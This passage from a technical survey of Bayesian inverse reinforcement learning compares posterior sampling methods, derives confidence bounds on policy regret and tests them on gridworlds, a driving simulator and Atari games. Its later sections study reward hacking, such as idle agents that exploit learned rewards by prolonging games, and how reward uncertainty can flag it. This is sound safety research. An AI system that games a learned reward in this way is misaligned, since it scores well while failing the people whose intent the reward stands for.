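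These samples show that the accurate posterior is far from a bell curve. The 3 × 3 grid has a goal worth 10 in one corner and a hazard worth −30 beside it. The posterior for the hazard's reward is strongly skewed, and the rewards of different cells are correlated, sometimes very tightly. For example, the goal's reward can be negative only if the other cells' rewards are negative too, in which case the demonstrator might have headed for the goal just to stop losing points. A method that treats the cells as independent would sample combinations that the demonstrations rule out. Because a return adds up the rewards of many cells, these combinations would distort the tail of the return distribution even if each cell's distribution were correct.

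For tasks with continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a neural network that outputs action values. The method is exact only in small environments with known transitions. In three simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft, the algorithm had only the transitions in the demonstrations, so Bajgar and colleagues estimated each reward from a single observed next state. Each run took 2 to 19 hours, even though the networks were very small, with 8 to 48 hidden units.

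### Fitting a simpler distribution

Variational inference is faster because it turns sampling into optimisation. The analyst chooses a family of simple distributions, such as normal ones, and a program searches for the member closest to the posterior. Chan and van der Schaar introduced this approach to Bayesian IRL with AVRIL, which trains two neural networks together. The reward network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state. The other network outputs one set of action values. The training objective has three parts:

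- The action values should make the demonstrated actions probable.
- The reward distribution should stay close to the prior.
- The reward implied by the action values, Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), should be probable under the reward distribution. A number λ sets the weight of this part.

*X-KD* (2026), a paper on training language models to imitate larger ones, points out that the likelihood in AVRIL does not depend on the reward, so only the last term connects the reward to the person's behaviour.

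AVRIL trains once instead of planning thousands of times, and took one to five minutes on the control tasks. It also works where experiments aren't allowed. Chan and van der Schaar applied it to intensive-care records to learn when doctors put patients on a ventilator, and it predicted withheld decisions more accurately than the alternatives they tried.

AVRIL's weakness is that it uses a single set of action values, although each reward in the posterior has its own optimal set. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call this shortcut theoretically suspect. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) adds that the reward keeps changing while the action values are being learned, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning keeps it fixed. Tying the rewards to one set of action values also removes most of their spread. On the 3 × 3 grid,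 Bajgar and colleagues found that AVRIL's reward distributions for some cells were about four times narrower than the correct ones. AVRIL's distributions also made the true rewards of both the goal and the hazard extremely improbable.

The spread of AVRIL's distribution also depends heavily on λ. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* repeats the comparison on a similar grid, where MCMC gives standard deviations between 40 and 64 for most cells. With λ = 0.1, AVRIL's distribution is essentially the prior. With λ = 0.2, its standard deviation is below 0.2 in five of the nine cells, and with λ = 0.5 it is almost zero in eight. Chan and van der Schaar give no rule for choosing λ, so a bound computed from AVRIL would depend more on λ than on the demonstrations.

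The assumption of a normal distribution causes errors of its own, even when the spread is right. In the route example r has a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 4.2. Replacing the four values with normal distributions changes the regrets at α = 0.95 as follows:

| Distribution of r | VaR of Short | CVaR of Short | CVaR of Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four values | 6 | 34 | 4 |
| Normal, same mean and standard deviation | 13.3 | 16.9 | 18.1 |
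| Normal, standard deviation four times smaller | 2.9 | 3.8 | 5.0 |

The normal distribution with the correct spread more than doubles Short's VaR. It halves Short's CVaR, however, because it gives r = 20 or more a probability of only about 1 in 50,000. It also gives a 26% probability to negative values of r, which would make red cells desirable, so Long looks risky. Short has the lower CVaR under both normal distributions, although its true CVaR is more than eight times Long's.

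*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces QVIRL, which keeps the speed of variational inference but fits a distribution over the action values themselves. For each state and action, a neural network outputs the mean and standard deviation of the optimal action value, along with a short list of coordinates. The closer the coordinates of two state–action pairs, the more strongly QVIRL correlates their values. These correlations are necessary because the person's choices provide information only about the differences between action values. Adding 10 to the value of every action in a state would not change what the person does there, so the distribution must allow those values to rise and fall together.

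The same subtraction as in ValueWalk then gives the distribution of rewards, but it involves the largest of several uncertain values, which isn't normally distributed even though each value is. QVIRL uses Charles Clark's 1961 method, which takes the maximum of two variables at a time and replaces each result with a normal distribution of matching mean and variance. A second approximation gives the probability of the demonstrated actions when the action values are uncertain. With these approximations, ordinary gradient descent can adjust the network to make the demonstrations probable while keeping the rewards close to the prior.

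To check the result, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses 100 random 8 × 8 grids with five short demonstrations each, and treats 5,000 ValueWalk samples as the correct posterior. It gives AVRIL extra help by tuning its λ on separate grids.

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
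| Average distance from the ValueWalk posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |

QVIRL's intervals are about as well calibrated as those from MCMC, while AVRIL's 90% intervals miss nearly half of the true rewards. But even if a 90% interval has correct coverage for single cells, the tail of a policy's return may still be wrong, because the interval can miss too often on one side and too seldom on the other. In the 3 × 3 grid, many of the true reward distributions have a longer tail on the negative side, which a normal distribution can't reproduce.

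*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests the tail more directly, using policies that each method optimised for the worst 10% of rewards in its own posterior. It reports their average return in the worst 10% of the ValueWalk posterior, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal one 100. ValueWalk's policy scored 62.1, QVIRL's 49.7 and AVRIL's 14.0. QVIRL's ordinary policy, optimised for the mean, scored 49.0. Optimising for the tail therefore raised QVIRL's score there by less than one point, well within the margin of error, and lowered its mean return by 17 points, which suggests that the policy was guarding at least partly against the wrong rewards.

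QVIRL is also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. After 20 expert games of each, it scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no distribution over rewards, scored 20.0 and 740, and AVRIL scored −5.2 and 658. QVIRL gave much higher probabilities to the expert's actions in games it hadn't seen. Training took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders on one GPU, and 2 to 15 minutes on a single CPU core for the smaller tasks.

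These results show that QVIRL can play the games, but not that its reward distribution is right, because MCMC can't provide a reference posterior at this scale. One reason to doubt the distribution is that the width of its tail depends partly on a weight that the analyst chooses and the demonstrations don't determine. On a small grid, Bayes' rule fixes the balance between fitting the demonstrations and staying close to the prior. In larger tasks, QVIRL can compare the rewards with the prior only at a sample of states, so the analyst has to decide how heavily to weight that comparison. AVRIL's λ creates the same problem, apparently with more drastic effects.

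### Ensembles and dropout

Ensembles and dropout are substitutes that need less computation and don't apply Bayes' rule to the reward. An ensemble is several networks trained from different random starting values on different excerpts of the same data, and their disagreement measures uncertainty. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a single network during training. Switching off different parts afterwards produces many different predictions. Brown and colleagues compared both methods with Bayesian REX on Atari games, using five reward networks for the ensemble and 50 random patterns for dropout. They evaluated four agents, A to D, saved at successive stages of training, and an idle agent that scores 0.

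In the shooting game Beam Rider, the ensemble's mean predictions ranked agents A to D correctly, but its 5th percentiles placed D (−304) below A (−119.5), although D scores almost six times as many points. Part of the error comes from the calculation, which subtracts each network's average prediction for A from that network's predictions and so makes all five networks agree about A on average. A's −119.5 therefore reflects only variation between games, while D's −304 also includes the networks' disagreement about the reward.

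Five networks are too few to estimate a 5% tail, and using more games wouldn't fix that. Each network rated 100 games per agent, so the 5th percentile is roughly the 25th lowest of 500 predictions, and one network with low predictions could supply all 25. In Breakout and Seaquest, even the ensemble's means wrongly ranked the weakest agent, A, above the other three, though the ensemble did give the idle agent a very low 5th percentile in both.

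Dropout made the more dangerous mistake, because anyone relying on its bounds in Breakout or Seaquest would choose the idle agent, which does nothing, over agent D. The idle agent's 5th percentile was 3,912 in Breakout, compared with 28.5 for D, and 10,479 in Seaquest, compared with 214. Bayesian REX also overrated the idle agent in Seaquest, but in Breakout it gave the idle agent a lower 5th percentile than D. In Beam Rider and Space Invaders, dropout's bounds correctly showed that the idle agent was risky.

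Brown and colleagues also cite Ian Osband's argument that the spread of dropout's predictions does not shrink to zero as data is added. If he is right, asking the person for more preferences would not reliably tighten a bound based on dropout.

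## Computing the bound from the samples

Brown and Niekum turn the sampled rewards into a bound on the VaR of the regret that allows for sampling error. Their algorithm takes the MDP without its reward, the demonstrations, the evaluation policy π and three settings: the demonstrator's reliability β, the risk level α and the tolerated chance of error δ. It has six steps:

1. Draw N rewards R₁, …, R_N from the posterior.
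2. For each reward, find the best policy and its return V*(Rᵢ).
3. Subtract the evaluation policy's return under the same reward to get the regret, Zᵢ = V*(Rᵢ) − V(π, Rᵢ).
4. Sort the regrets from smallest to largest, Y₁ ≤ Y₂ ≤ … ≤ Y_N.
5. Calculate the position k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉.
6. Report Y_k.

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − δ (1.645 for δ = 0.05), and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number.

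### Why the 961st of 1,000 regrets

With 1,000 draws, the obvious estimate of the VaR at α = 0.95 is the 950th value in the sorted list. That value is below the true VaR in about half of all samples, so a bound has to use a later position, and the binomial distribution determines how much later.

Let v be the true VaR, and suppose for now that the regret varies continuously. Each independent draw then falls below v with probability α. The number of draws below v, called B here, behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. The k-th sorted regret is at least v exactly when no more than k − 1 draws fall below v, so

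P(Y_k ≥ v) = P(B ≤ k − 1) = Σ C(N, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, k − 1

The right position is the smallest k for which this probability reaches 1 − δ. The argument uses only the ranks of the draws, so it holds for any regret distribution, including skewed ones that a normal approximation to the rewards would get wrong.

For large N, B is approximately normal with mean Nα and standard deviation √(Nα(1 − α)). With N = 1,000 and α = 0.95, the mean is 950 and the standard deviation is 6.9. Adding 1.645 standard deviations (11.3) to the mean and subtracting 0.5 gives 960.8, which rounds up to k = 961.

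The half is a continuity correction, which compensates for replacing whole-number counts with a smooth curve, but it has the wrong sign. Brown and Niekum's published sum runs from 1 to k instead of from 0 to k − 1, which shifts the result by one position. In the dissertation, Brown corrects the sum and replaces the normal approximation with the exact binomial distribution. The exact calculation gives the 961st value a confidence of 94.0% and the 962nd a confidence of 95.6%. With 1,000 draws, the difference rarely matters.

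*Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) traces this use of sorted samples to the statistician Samuel Wilks in 1941 and describes its main weakness. Because k must be a whole number, the actual confidence usually exceeds the requested level, and the limit is often more extreme than necessary. The excess is small for the 962nd of 1,000 values but can be large in small samples.

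### The smallest usable sample

If N is too small, even the largest regret in the sample is not a reliable bound. All N draws fall below v with probability αᴺ, so the largest one gives 95% confidence only if αᴺ ≤ 0.05, or

N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln α

The minimum is 59 independent draws at α = 0.95, 299 at α = 0.99 and 2,995 at α = 0.999. It doesn't depend on how many features the reward has, although more features usually make independent draws harder to obtain.

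Engineers use the same arithmetic to decide how many times to run a computationally demanding simulation. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) describe 59 runs as a common choice in the nuclear industry, and Dakota, a simulation toolkit from Sandia National Laboratories, uses 59 as its default sample size for this method. But such a small sample gives a loose bound. In a test by Hallee and Metzroth where the true 95th percentile was 1.645, the bound from 59 runs was 2.313, or 41% above the true value. Using the second-largest result from 93 runs reduced the excess to 29%.

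Brown and Niekum's formula returns a bound even when the sample is too small for the stated confidence. With 30 draws and α = 0.95, it selects the 30th value as though it were a 95% bound, but the actual confidence is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The exact binomial calculation would show that none of the 30 values is high enough for 95% confidence.

### A borderline case: the Short route

In the route example, the exact VaR of Short's regret at α = 0.95 is 6. Among 1,000 independent draws, about 50 will have r = 20, and their regrets of 34 come last in the sorted list. The bound is the 961st value, so it is 34 whenever at least 40 draws have r = 20, which happens with probability 94%.

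The bound of 34 is still correct, because it is above the true VaR of 6. It is so high because the regret is at most 6 with a probability of exactly 0.95. If that probability were even slightly lower, the VaR would be 34, and no finite sample can rule this out. Drawing 10,000 rewards doesn't help, since the bound is still 34 about 95% of the time. The 950th value is also an unreliable estimate of the VaR, because it is 34 in 46% of samples and 6 in the rest.

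More draws do help when the case is less finely balanced. Suppose r = 20 had a probability of 4% instead of 5%, with the other 1% moved to r = 1. The VaR would still be 6, and the bound would be 34 in about half of all samples of 1,000 but in fewer than 0.1% of samples of 10,000. The larger sample would bound the VaR more tightly, but the result would no longer show that a regret of 34 is possible.

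CVaR would keep that information. Brown and Niekum note that their method could use any risk measure that can be computed from samples in place of VaR. CVaR is easy to estimate, but the counting argument above applies only to quantiles. The ranks of the sampled regrets don't limit how large the regret could be under an unsampled reward, so a confidence bound on CVaR also requires a limit on the largest possible regret.

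### When the draws are correlated

The binomial calculation assumes independent draws, but consecutive rewards in a Markov chain resemble each other. High-regret draws then tend to come in runs, and B varies more from one chain to the next than the binomial distribution allows. The formula therefore selects too low a position, and the actual confidence is less than 95%.

Brown and Niekum run the chain for 10,000 steps, discard the first 100 and keep every 20th of the rest, which leaves 495 rewards. The formula gives the 478th value for α = 0.95 and the 494th for α = 0.99. Thinning the chain reduces the correlation between draws but doesn't guarantee that they are independent.

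One remedy is to use the effective sample size. If 1,000 correlated draws carry as much information as 200 independent ones, the standard deviation of B is √5 times larger, at 15.4 instead of 6.9, and k rises from 961 to 975. If they are equivalent to only 50 independent draws, which is below the minimum of 59, even the largest regret in the sample is not a 95% bound. The analyst should measure the correlation in whether the regret exceeds the estimated quantile, because a chain may explore typical rewards quickly but reach the tail rarely and then stay there for a long time.

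Another remedy is to estimate the error from blocks of consecutive draws, which preserve the correlation. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles* (2012) takes every block of b consecutive draws from a chain of length n, which gives n − b + 1 overlapping blocks, and computes the quantile ξᵢ within each. The spread of these values around their mean ξ̄ gives

γ̂² = b / (n − b + 1) · Σ (ξᵢ − ξ̄)²

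The standard error of the quantile estimated from the whole chain is then γ̂/√n, and adding 1.645 standard errors to the estimate gives an approximate 95% upper bound.

*Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal* (2024) uses a block bootstrap. A bootstrap creates many artificial samples by redrawing from the original one. An ordinary bootstrap redraws single values, which destroys the correlation between successive draws, so the block version redraws whole blocks instead. With four draws and blocks of two, it can produce draws 1, 2, 1, 2 or 3, 4, 3, 4, but not 1, 3, 1, 3. The analyst has to choose the block length. Short blocks break up the correlation, while long ones leave few distinct blocks.

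The standard-error method also assumes that the regret distribution is smooth near the quantile. For Short, the estimated quantile is either 6 or 34, so adding a multiple of the standard error gives a value that the regret cannot take. Counting with an effective sample size is more suitable here. Neither method helps if the chain has missed a whole peak of the posterior, although running several chains from distant starting points may reveal the missing peak.

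### One policy evaluation for all rewards

Steps 2 and 3 of the algorithm require two returns for every sampled reward, but most of the work is avoidable when the reward is linear in known features. PolicyWalk has already found the best policy for each reward to calculate the likelihood, so Brown suggests storing V* at that point. The evaluation policy's feature counts μ(π) need to be calculated only once. If each row of a matrix W is a sampled weight vector, Wμ(π) contains the policy's return under every sampled reward.

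In the route example, the rows of W are (−1, −r) and Short's feature counts are (2, 2), so one multiplication gives all four of Short's returns: −4, −6, −14 and −42.

Brown and colleagues calculate that this reduces the computation needed to evaluate a policy from O(N|S|³) to O(|S|³ + Nd), where |S| is the number of states and d is the number of features. For 1,000 rewards on a 9 × 9 grid with eight features, the number of operations falls from about 530 million to about 540,000. Evaluating another policy requires only its feature counts, because the sampled weights and stored values of V* stay the same.

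The shortcut is less useful for bounding regret when the sampler does no planning. Bayesian REX, for example, has no stored values of V*, so bounding regret would require training a new agent for every sampled reward.

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the analyst has to estimate the feature counts by running the policy. This adds estimation error that the 95% confidence level doesn't account for.

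### Bounds that need no posterior

Older guarantees avoid the posterior by comparing what the robot and the demonstrator experience. The simplest is the worst-case feature-count bound from the section on choosing a guarantee, which equals the largest difference between their feature counts. Its proof takes one line. If μ_E denotes the demonstrator's feature counts, then

w · (μ_E − μ(π)) ≤ Σ |wᵢ| · |μ_E,ᵢ − μᵢ(π)| ≤ maxᵢ |μ_E,ᵢ − μᵢ(π)|

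The last step holds because the absolute weights sum to 1. Abbeel and Ng used the straight-line distance between the two sets of counts, which is never smaller than the largest single difference. For a robot that takes Short after a demonstration of Long, the straight-line distance gives a bound of 6.3, while the largest difference gives a tighter bound of 6.

The proof assumes exact counts, but in practice the analyst can only average them over the available demonstrations, which have to be complete.

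Abbeel and Ng account for the error in the estimated counts with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to be from its expected value. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, apply the same inequality to a different learning algorithm. If each feature lies between −1 and 1, its discounted total lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ). For all d estimated counts to be within ε′ of the true ones with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

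m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2d/δ)

demonstrations. Syed and Schapire allow a third of the total error for this step, even if planning is exact. Brown and Niekum solve their condition for the total error ε, which gives a bound for a fixed number of demonstrations:

ε = 3/(1 − γ) · √( (2/m) · ln(2d/δ) )

Solving Abbeel and Ng's condition in the same way gives

ε = 1/(1 − γ) · √( (2d/m) · ln(2d/δ) )

Brown and Niekum describe Syed and Schapire's bound as the tighter of the two, but this is true only with more than nine features.

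Both bounds shrink slowly, since halving ε takes four times as many demonstrations. They also depend only on the number of demonstrations, not on what the person did in them. A demonstration in which the person repeatedly gives something up to avoid red reduces the bound by the same amount as one in which no red cell is nearby.

### Results on 200 random grids

Brown and Niekum compare these bounds on 200 random 9 × 9 grids. Each cell has one of eight terrain types, and each type has its own reward. The agent can move in four directions, but 30% of the time it slips sideways instead. The discount factor is 0.9, and there are nine possible starting cells, which the demonstrations use in rotation. Each demonstration is 100 steps long and comes from the optimal policy for that grid's true reward, so Brown and Niekum set β to 100, which assumes almost perfect choices. They also remove repeated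 state–action pairs, because the likelihood is sensitive to pairs that occur much more often than others.

In the first test, the evaluation policy is optimal for the most probable reward. The feature-count bound is always correct, meaning at least as large as the true regret, and the VaR bounds are also highly accurate and much tighter. In the comparison with the Hoeffding bound, the evaluation policy comes from Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, to which that bound also applies:

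| Bound, with 95% confidence | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR of regret, α = 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| VaR of regret, α = 0.99 | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.6 | 63.8 | 47.5 | 1.00 |

Accuracy is the share of grids on which the bound was correct. Brown and Niekum calculate that the Hoeffding bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach the 0.94 accuracy that the VaR bound achieves with one.

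The published figures have two problems, but neither changes the overall conclusion. For eight features, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the formula above gives 102, 46 and 34 instead of the published 142.6, 63.8 and 47.5, and about 11,800 demonstrations instead of 23,146. Brown and Niekum also describe the numbers in the table both as bounds and as average errors (the bound minus the true regret). If the VaR figures are errors, the VaR bounds are somewhat higher.

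All the Hoeffding figures are uninformative because the regret on these grids can't exceed 10. The absolute values of the weights sum to 1, so the rewards of two cells differ by at most 1, and a difference of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. According to the formula, Syed and Schapire's bound falls below 10 only with at least 104 demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's bound is slightly lower with eight features and falls below 10 with 93.

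The accuracy of 0.98 is close to what the theory predicts. If the true reward is a random draw from the posterior, its regret is equally likely to take any position among the 495 sampled regrets, so it is at or below the 478th with probability 478/496, or 96.4%. With only 200 grids, the difference between 96.4% and 98% could easily be due to chance. For α = 0.99, the same calculation gives 99.6%.

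The supposition is reasonable here because Brown and Niekum drew the true weights from the same uniform distribution they used as the prior, and the demonstrators were as reliable as the model assumed. The experiment therefore shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but not how often those assumptions hold for people. In a separate test with noisy demonstrators, the bound often failed when β was set too high.

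Brown and Niekum also test deliberately flawed policies. They start from the optimal policy for the true reward and replace its action with a worse one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. With no changes, every bound is correct because the true regret is zero and a regret bound can't be negative. Accuracy falls as the number of changes increases, except for the VaR bound at α = 0.99, whose accuracy after nine demonstrations still exceeds 95% with 64 cells changed. The VaR bounds are often four times tighter than the feature-count bound.

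This test is harder than the first in one respect, because Brown and Niekum construct the flawed policies from the true reward. The choice of policy therefore depends on information that is not in the demonstrations, and the 96.4% calculation no longer applies. The same problem could occur in practice if, for example, an engineer who knows what customers want tunes a policy by hand and then evaluates it against a posterior computed without that knowledge.

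### Why the comparison is uneven

The VaR bound is more than a hundred times smaller than the Hoeffding bound, but it is a weaker guarantee. The Hoeffding bound is frequentist, so its 95% confidence level holds for every reward that is linear in the known features, even one with almost no prior probability. It also doesn't require a value for β, because it bounds the robot's shortfall relative to the demonstrator's actual performance, however poor that is. On the test grids the demonstrators are optimal, so this shortfall is the same as the regret.

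The VaR bound depends on the prior and on the model of human choice, but it can use much more of the information in each demonstration. Hoeffding's inequality uses a 100-step trajectory as a single observation of the feature counts, while Bayesian IRL uses it as up to 100 separate choices, each of which is evidence against rewards that would have made another action better. With β = 100, one choice can almost rule out a reward. This is partly why the VaR bound falls by a factor of seven between the first and the ninth demonstration, while the Hoeffding bound falls by a factor of three. The rotation of starting cells also contributes, since after nine demonstrations the agent has seen the person start from every cell.

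Much of the looseness of the Hoeffding bound comes from random variation in the demonstrations. Without that variation, comparing feature counts can give a stronger guarantee than the posterior. Every move on the robot's floor has a certain outcome, so if the person always takes Long, one demonstration reveals the exact counts (8, 0). A robot that also takes Long has the same counts, so its return equals the person's for every value of r, including values outside the four candidates. The VaR of its regret may still be positive, because r could be 1 or 2 and the person could have taken the longer route by mistake. Matching feature counts is therefore the better guarantee for a robot that only has to do as well as a trusted demonstrator. The posterior is needed when the robot's policy departs from the demonstrations, or when the demonstrator's own performance is not good enough.

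## Ranking policies and flagging reward hacking

An engineer often has to choose among several candidate policies. Brown and colleagues compare policies by their mean return over the sampled rewards and by the 5th percentile of those returns, which is the 95% lower bound. These two measures can rank policies differently. In the route example, Short has a slightly higher mean than Long, but its 95% lower bound is −14, while Long returns −8 under every reward.

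A high mean with a very low bound can also be a sign of reward hacking, where a policy scores highly on the learned reward while doing badly on the intended one. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the sampled weights and Φ is the vector of the policy's feature counts, then

standard deviation of the return = √(Φᵀ Σ Φ)

The sampled rewards give roughly similar scores to a policy that resembles the demonstrations, because the demonstrations rule out most of the weights that would score it differently. A policy that exploits the learned reward usually gets its high score by doing an unusual amount of something, such as prolonging a game indefinitely. The demonstrations contain little evidence about whether that is good, so some sampled rewards score the policy very high and others very low.

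### Three drivers and one demonstration

Brown and Niekum test the ranking in a driving simulator. The car travels faster than the traffic on a three-lane highway, and at each step it can keep its lane or move one lane left or right. It can also leave the road on either side. The reward has six features: one for each lane, one for each roadside, and one for collisions. The only evidence is a demonstration of 100 consecutive choices, in which the car changes lanes at random but never hits another car or leaves the road.

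The three policies they compare all stay on the road. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions, with the VaR taken at α = 0.95 and 95% confidence:

| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound on regret | VaR bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Changes lanes at random, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

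The VaR bound ranks the policies correctly, but the feature-count bound puts the safe driver last because it depends only on the largest difference in a single feature. With γ = 0.9, the lane counts add up to about 10, so a demonstrator who uses all three lanes equally has a count of 3.3 for the right lane, while a car that never left that lane would have 10. Collisions happen less often than lane use, so even the policy that seeks them differs less from the demonstration. The bound of 5.51 would be the true regret only if the demonstrator cared solely about avoiding the right lane. The demonstrator kept choosing to drive there, so this reward has little posterior probability and barely affects the VaR.

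The test ranks only three policies, so a random ordering would be correct one time in six. The bounds for the safe and careless drivers are also close, although the safe driver never crashes and the careless one crashes almost 14 times.

### An agent that does nothing

Brown and colleagues repeat the exercise on Atari games, with rewards that Bayesian REX sampled from 12 ranked demonstrations. They reuse agents A to D, all trained on the true score, from the comparison with ensembles and dropout, and average each agent's features over 100 games.

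In Beam Rider, better agents also played longer games. A learned reward that added a little for every step would therefore fit the evidence, and an agent could exploit it by staying alive without playing. The idle agent, which never acts, was added to test this. After the ship is hit, the game sends no new enemies until the player moves, so the idle agent survives until the emulator stops.

| Beam Rider agent | Mean | 5th percentile | True score | Steps |
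|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1,373 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 | 1,413 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 | 2,390 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| Idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

Ranking these agents by the mean would put the idle one first, even though its 5th percentile is far below all the others. Both figures are extreme because they are totals over 100,000 steps. Per step, the idle agent's mean is only about 0.001, compared with 0.019 for D, and its 5th percentile is about −0.016. Under the posterior, an idle step could be worth slightly more or slightly less than zero, and this small uncertainty adds up over so many steps.

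### Two errors in Breakout

In Breakout, the idle agent never releases the ball. Brown and colleagues also evaluate an expert agent. They trained it on the most probable reward in the posterior, and it plays extremely well. They then take one game from each agent, rank the expert's game above all 12 demonstrations and the idle agent's below them, and sample the rewards again.

| Breakout agent | True score | Mean before | 5th percentile before | Mean after | 5th percentile after |
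|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Expert | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Idle | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

At first, the best agent ranks last by lower bound. The best demonstration scored only 32, so none of them showed the upper rows of bricks being hit, and Brown and colleagues suggest that the rankings couldn't rule out a reward for hitting only the lower rows. A very low bound therefore shows that a policy is unfamiliar, not that it is bad. The bound can also fail to flag a bad policy. The idle agent's bound is 1.0, slightly above A's, which doesn't look alarming.

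The two extra rankings correct both errors, but they already place these two agents correctly, so the second half of the table is not an independent test. It does show that the 64 learned features are enough to distinguish the expert from the idle agent, and that the correction leaves A to D in the right order. A wide gap between the mean and the bound is a good reason to have a person review the behaviour before making a decision.

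### When the lower bound is high too

The warning fails completely in Seaquest:

| Seaquest agent | True score | Mean before | 5th percentile before | Mean after | 5th percentile after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 339 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 827 | 53.6 | 24.1 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| C | 872 | 56.0 | 25.4 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| D | 888 | 55.8 | 25.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Idle | 0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | −321.7 | −578.2 |

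The idle agent's lower bound is more than 30 times D's. The two have the same mean reward per step, about 0.025, so the learned reward measures little more than how long the game lasts. The sampled rewards differ in how much each step is worth, but nearly all of them make it positive. A single ranked segment of 3,000 idle steps reversed this.

In Enduro and Space Invaders, doing nothing doesn't prolong the game. The idle agent has both the lowest mean and the lowest bound, so the bound adds nothing to the ranking. The bound penalised unfamiliar good play in Breakout, but it doesn't in these two games, where agents trained on the posterior mean reward beat every demonstration and have the highest bounds as well as the highest scores. The mean overrates the idle agent in three games. The lower bound clearly flags the agent in Beam Rider, gives an ambiguous result in Breakout and fails to flag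 the agent in Seaquest.

### People playing well, badly and deceptively

One of Brown's co-authors or Brown also played the games in deliberately different ways. All the Beam Rider demonstrations last 1,000 steps, and all the Enduro ones last 3,325:

| Game | Behaviour | True score | Mean | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Plays well | 1,092 | 12.4 | 5.8 |
| Beam Rider | Plays badly | 396 | 10.7 | 4.5 |
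| Beam Rider | Pretends to play, avoids hitting enemies | 176 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Beam Rider | Never shoots, seeks enemy bullets | 0 | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| Enduro | Drives well | 177 | 246.7 | −113.2 |
| Enduro | Passes cars, then lets them pass | 44 | 230.0 | −130.4 |
| Enduro | Stays beside the last car | 0 | 190.8 | −160.6 |
| Enduro | Rams other cars | 0 | 148.4 | −214.3 |

Both the mean and the bound rank every behaviour correctly. The deceptive Beam Rider player moves and fires as much as possible, so the result suggests that the learned reward depends on destroying enemies and not just on activity. The Enduro results are less reassuring, because the idle agent's mean (245.9) is almost the same as the good driver's and its 5th percentile (−31.7) is much higher. If both tests used the same sampled rewards, the bound ranks a car that crawls along the track above a person who drives well, perhaps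 because the training demonstrations came from partly trained agents, whose driving may look different from a human's.

In Space Invaders, the games differ in length, which again distorts the ranking:

| Space Invaders behaviour | True score | 5th percentile, whole game | 5th percentile, first 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays well | 515 | 89.2 | 22.8 |
| Shoots only two columns of aliens | 315 | 25.9 | 15.0 |
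| Fires constantly, never dodges | 210 | 18.6 | 17.1 |
| Shoots its own shelters | 80 | 20.6 | 13.3 |
| Dodges, never shoots | 0 | 19.8 | 11.9 |
| Hides behind a shelter | 0 | 39.0 | 13.8 |
| Fires, but misses on purpose | 0 | 29.9 | 11.3 |
| Seeks enemy fire | 0 | −13.2 | (game over after 266 steps) |

Over whole games, hiding and missing on purpose both rank above shooting two columns of aliens, because players who hide or miss survive longer. Over the first 600 steps, the three highest-scoring behaviours come first and the deceptive behaviour comes last.

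Equal length doesn't remove every error, though. Brown and colleagues compared the first 2,000 steps of three Beam Rider policies. One had learned to move back and forth between the enemies' firing lanes, which keeps the ship alive without scoring. This behavior came from an earlier version of the learned reward, and the bound correctly ranked the policy lowest, at 10.2. But the bound overrated a policy trained on the most probable reward in the same posterior used to compute the bound. That policy had a bound of 38.1 and a score of 649, while a policy trained on the true score had a bound of only 19.5 and a score of 2,135.

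### Errors that all the sampled rewards share

The spread of the returns can reveal an error only if the sampled rewards differ on it. Suppose one of the eight white cells on the Long route contains a hidden hole that would lower the robot's true return by 50. All four candidate rewards would still give Long a return of −8, so it would have no spread and would look like the safest policy available. Missing features like this one are a common cause of errors shared by all the sampled rewards. Brown and colleagues say that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the preferences are accurate and the random walk has explored the posterior properly.

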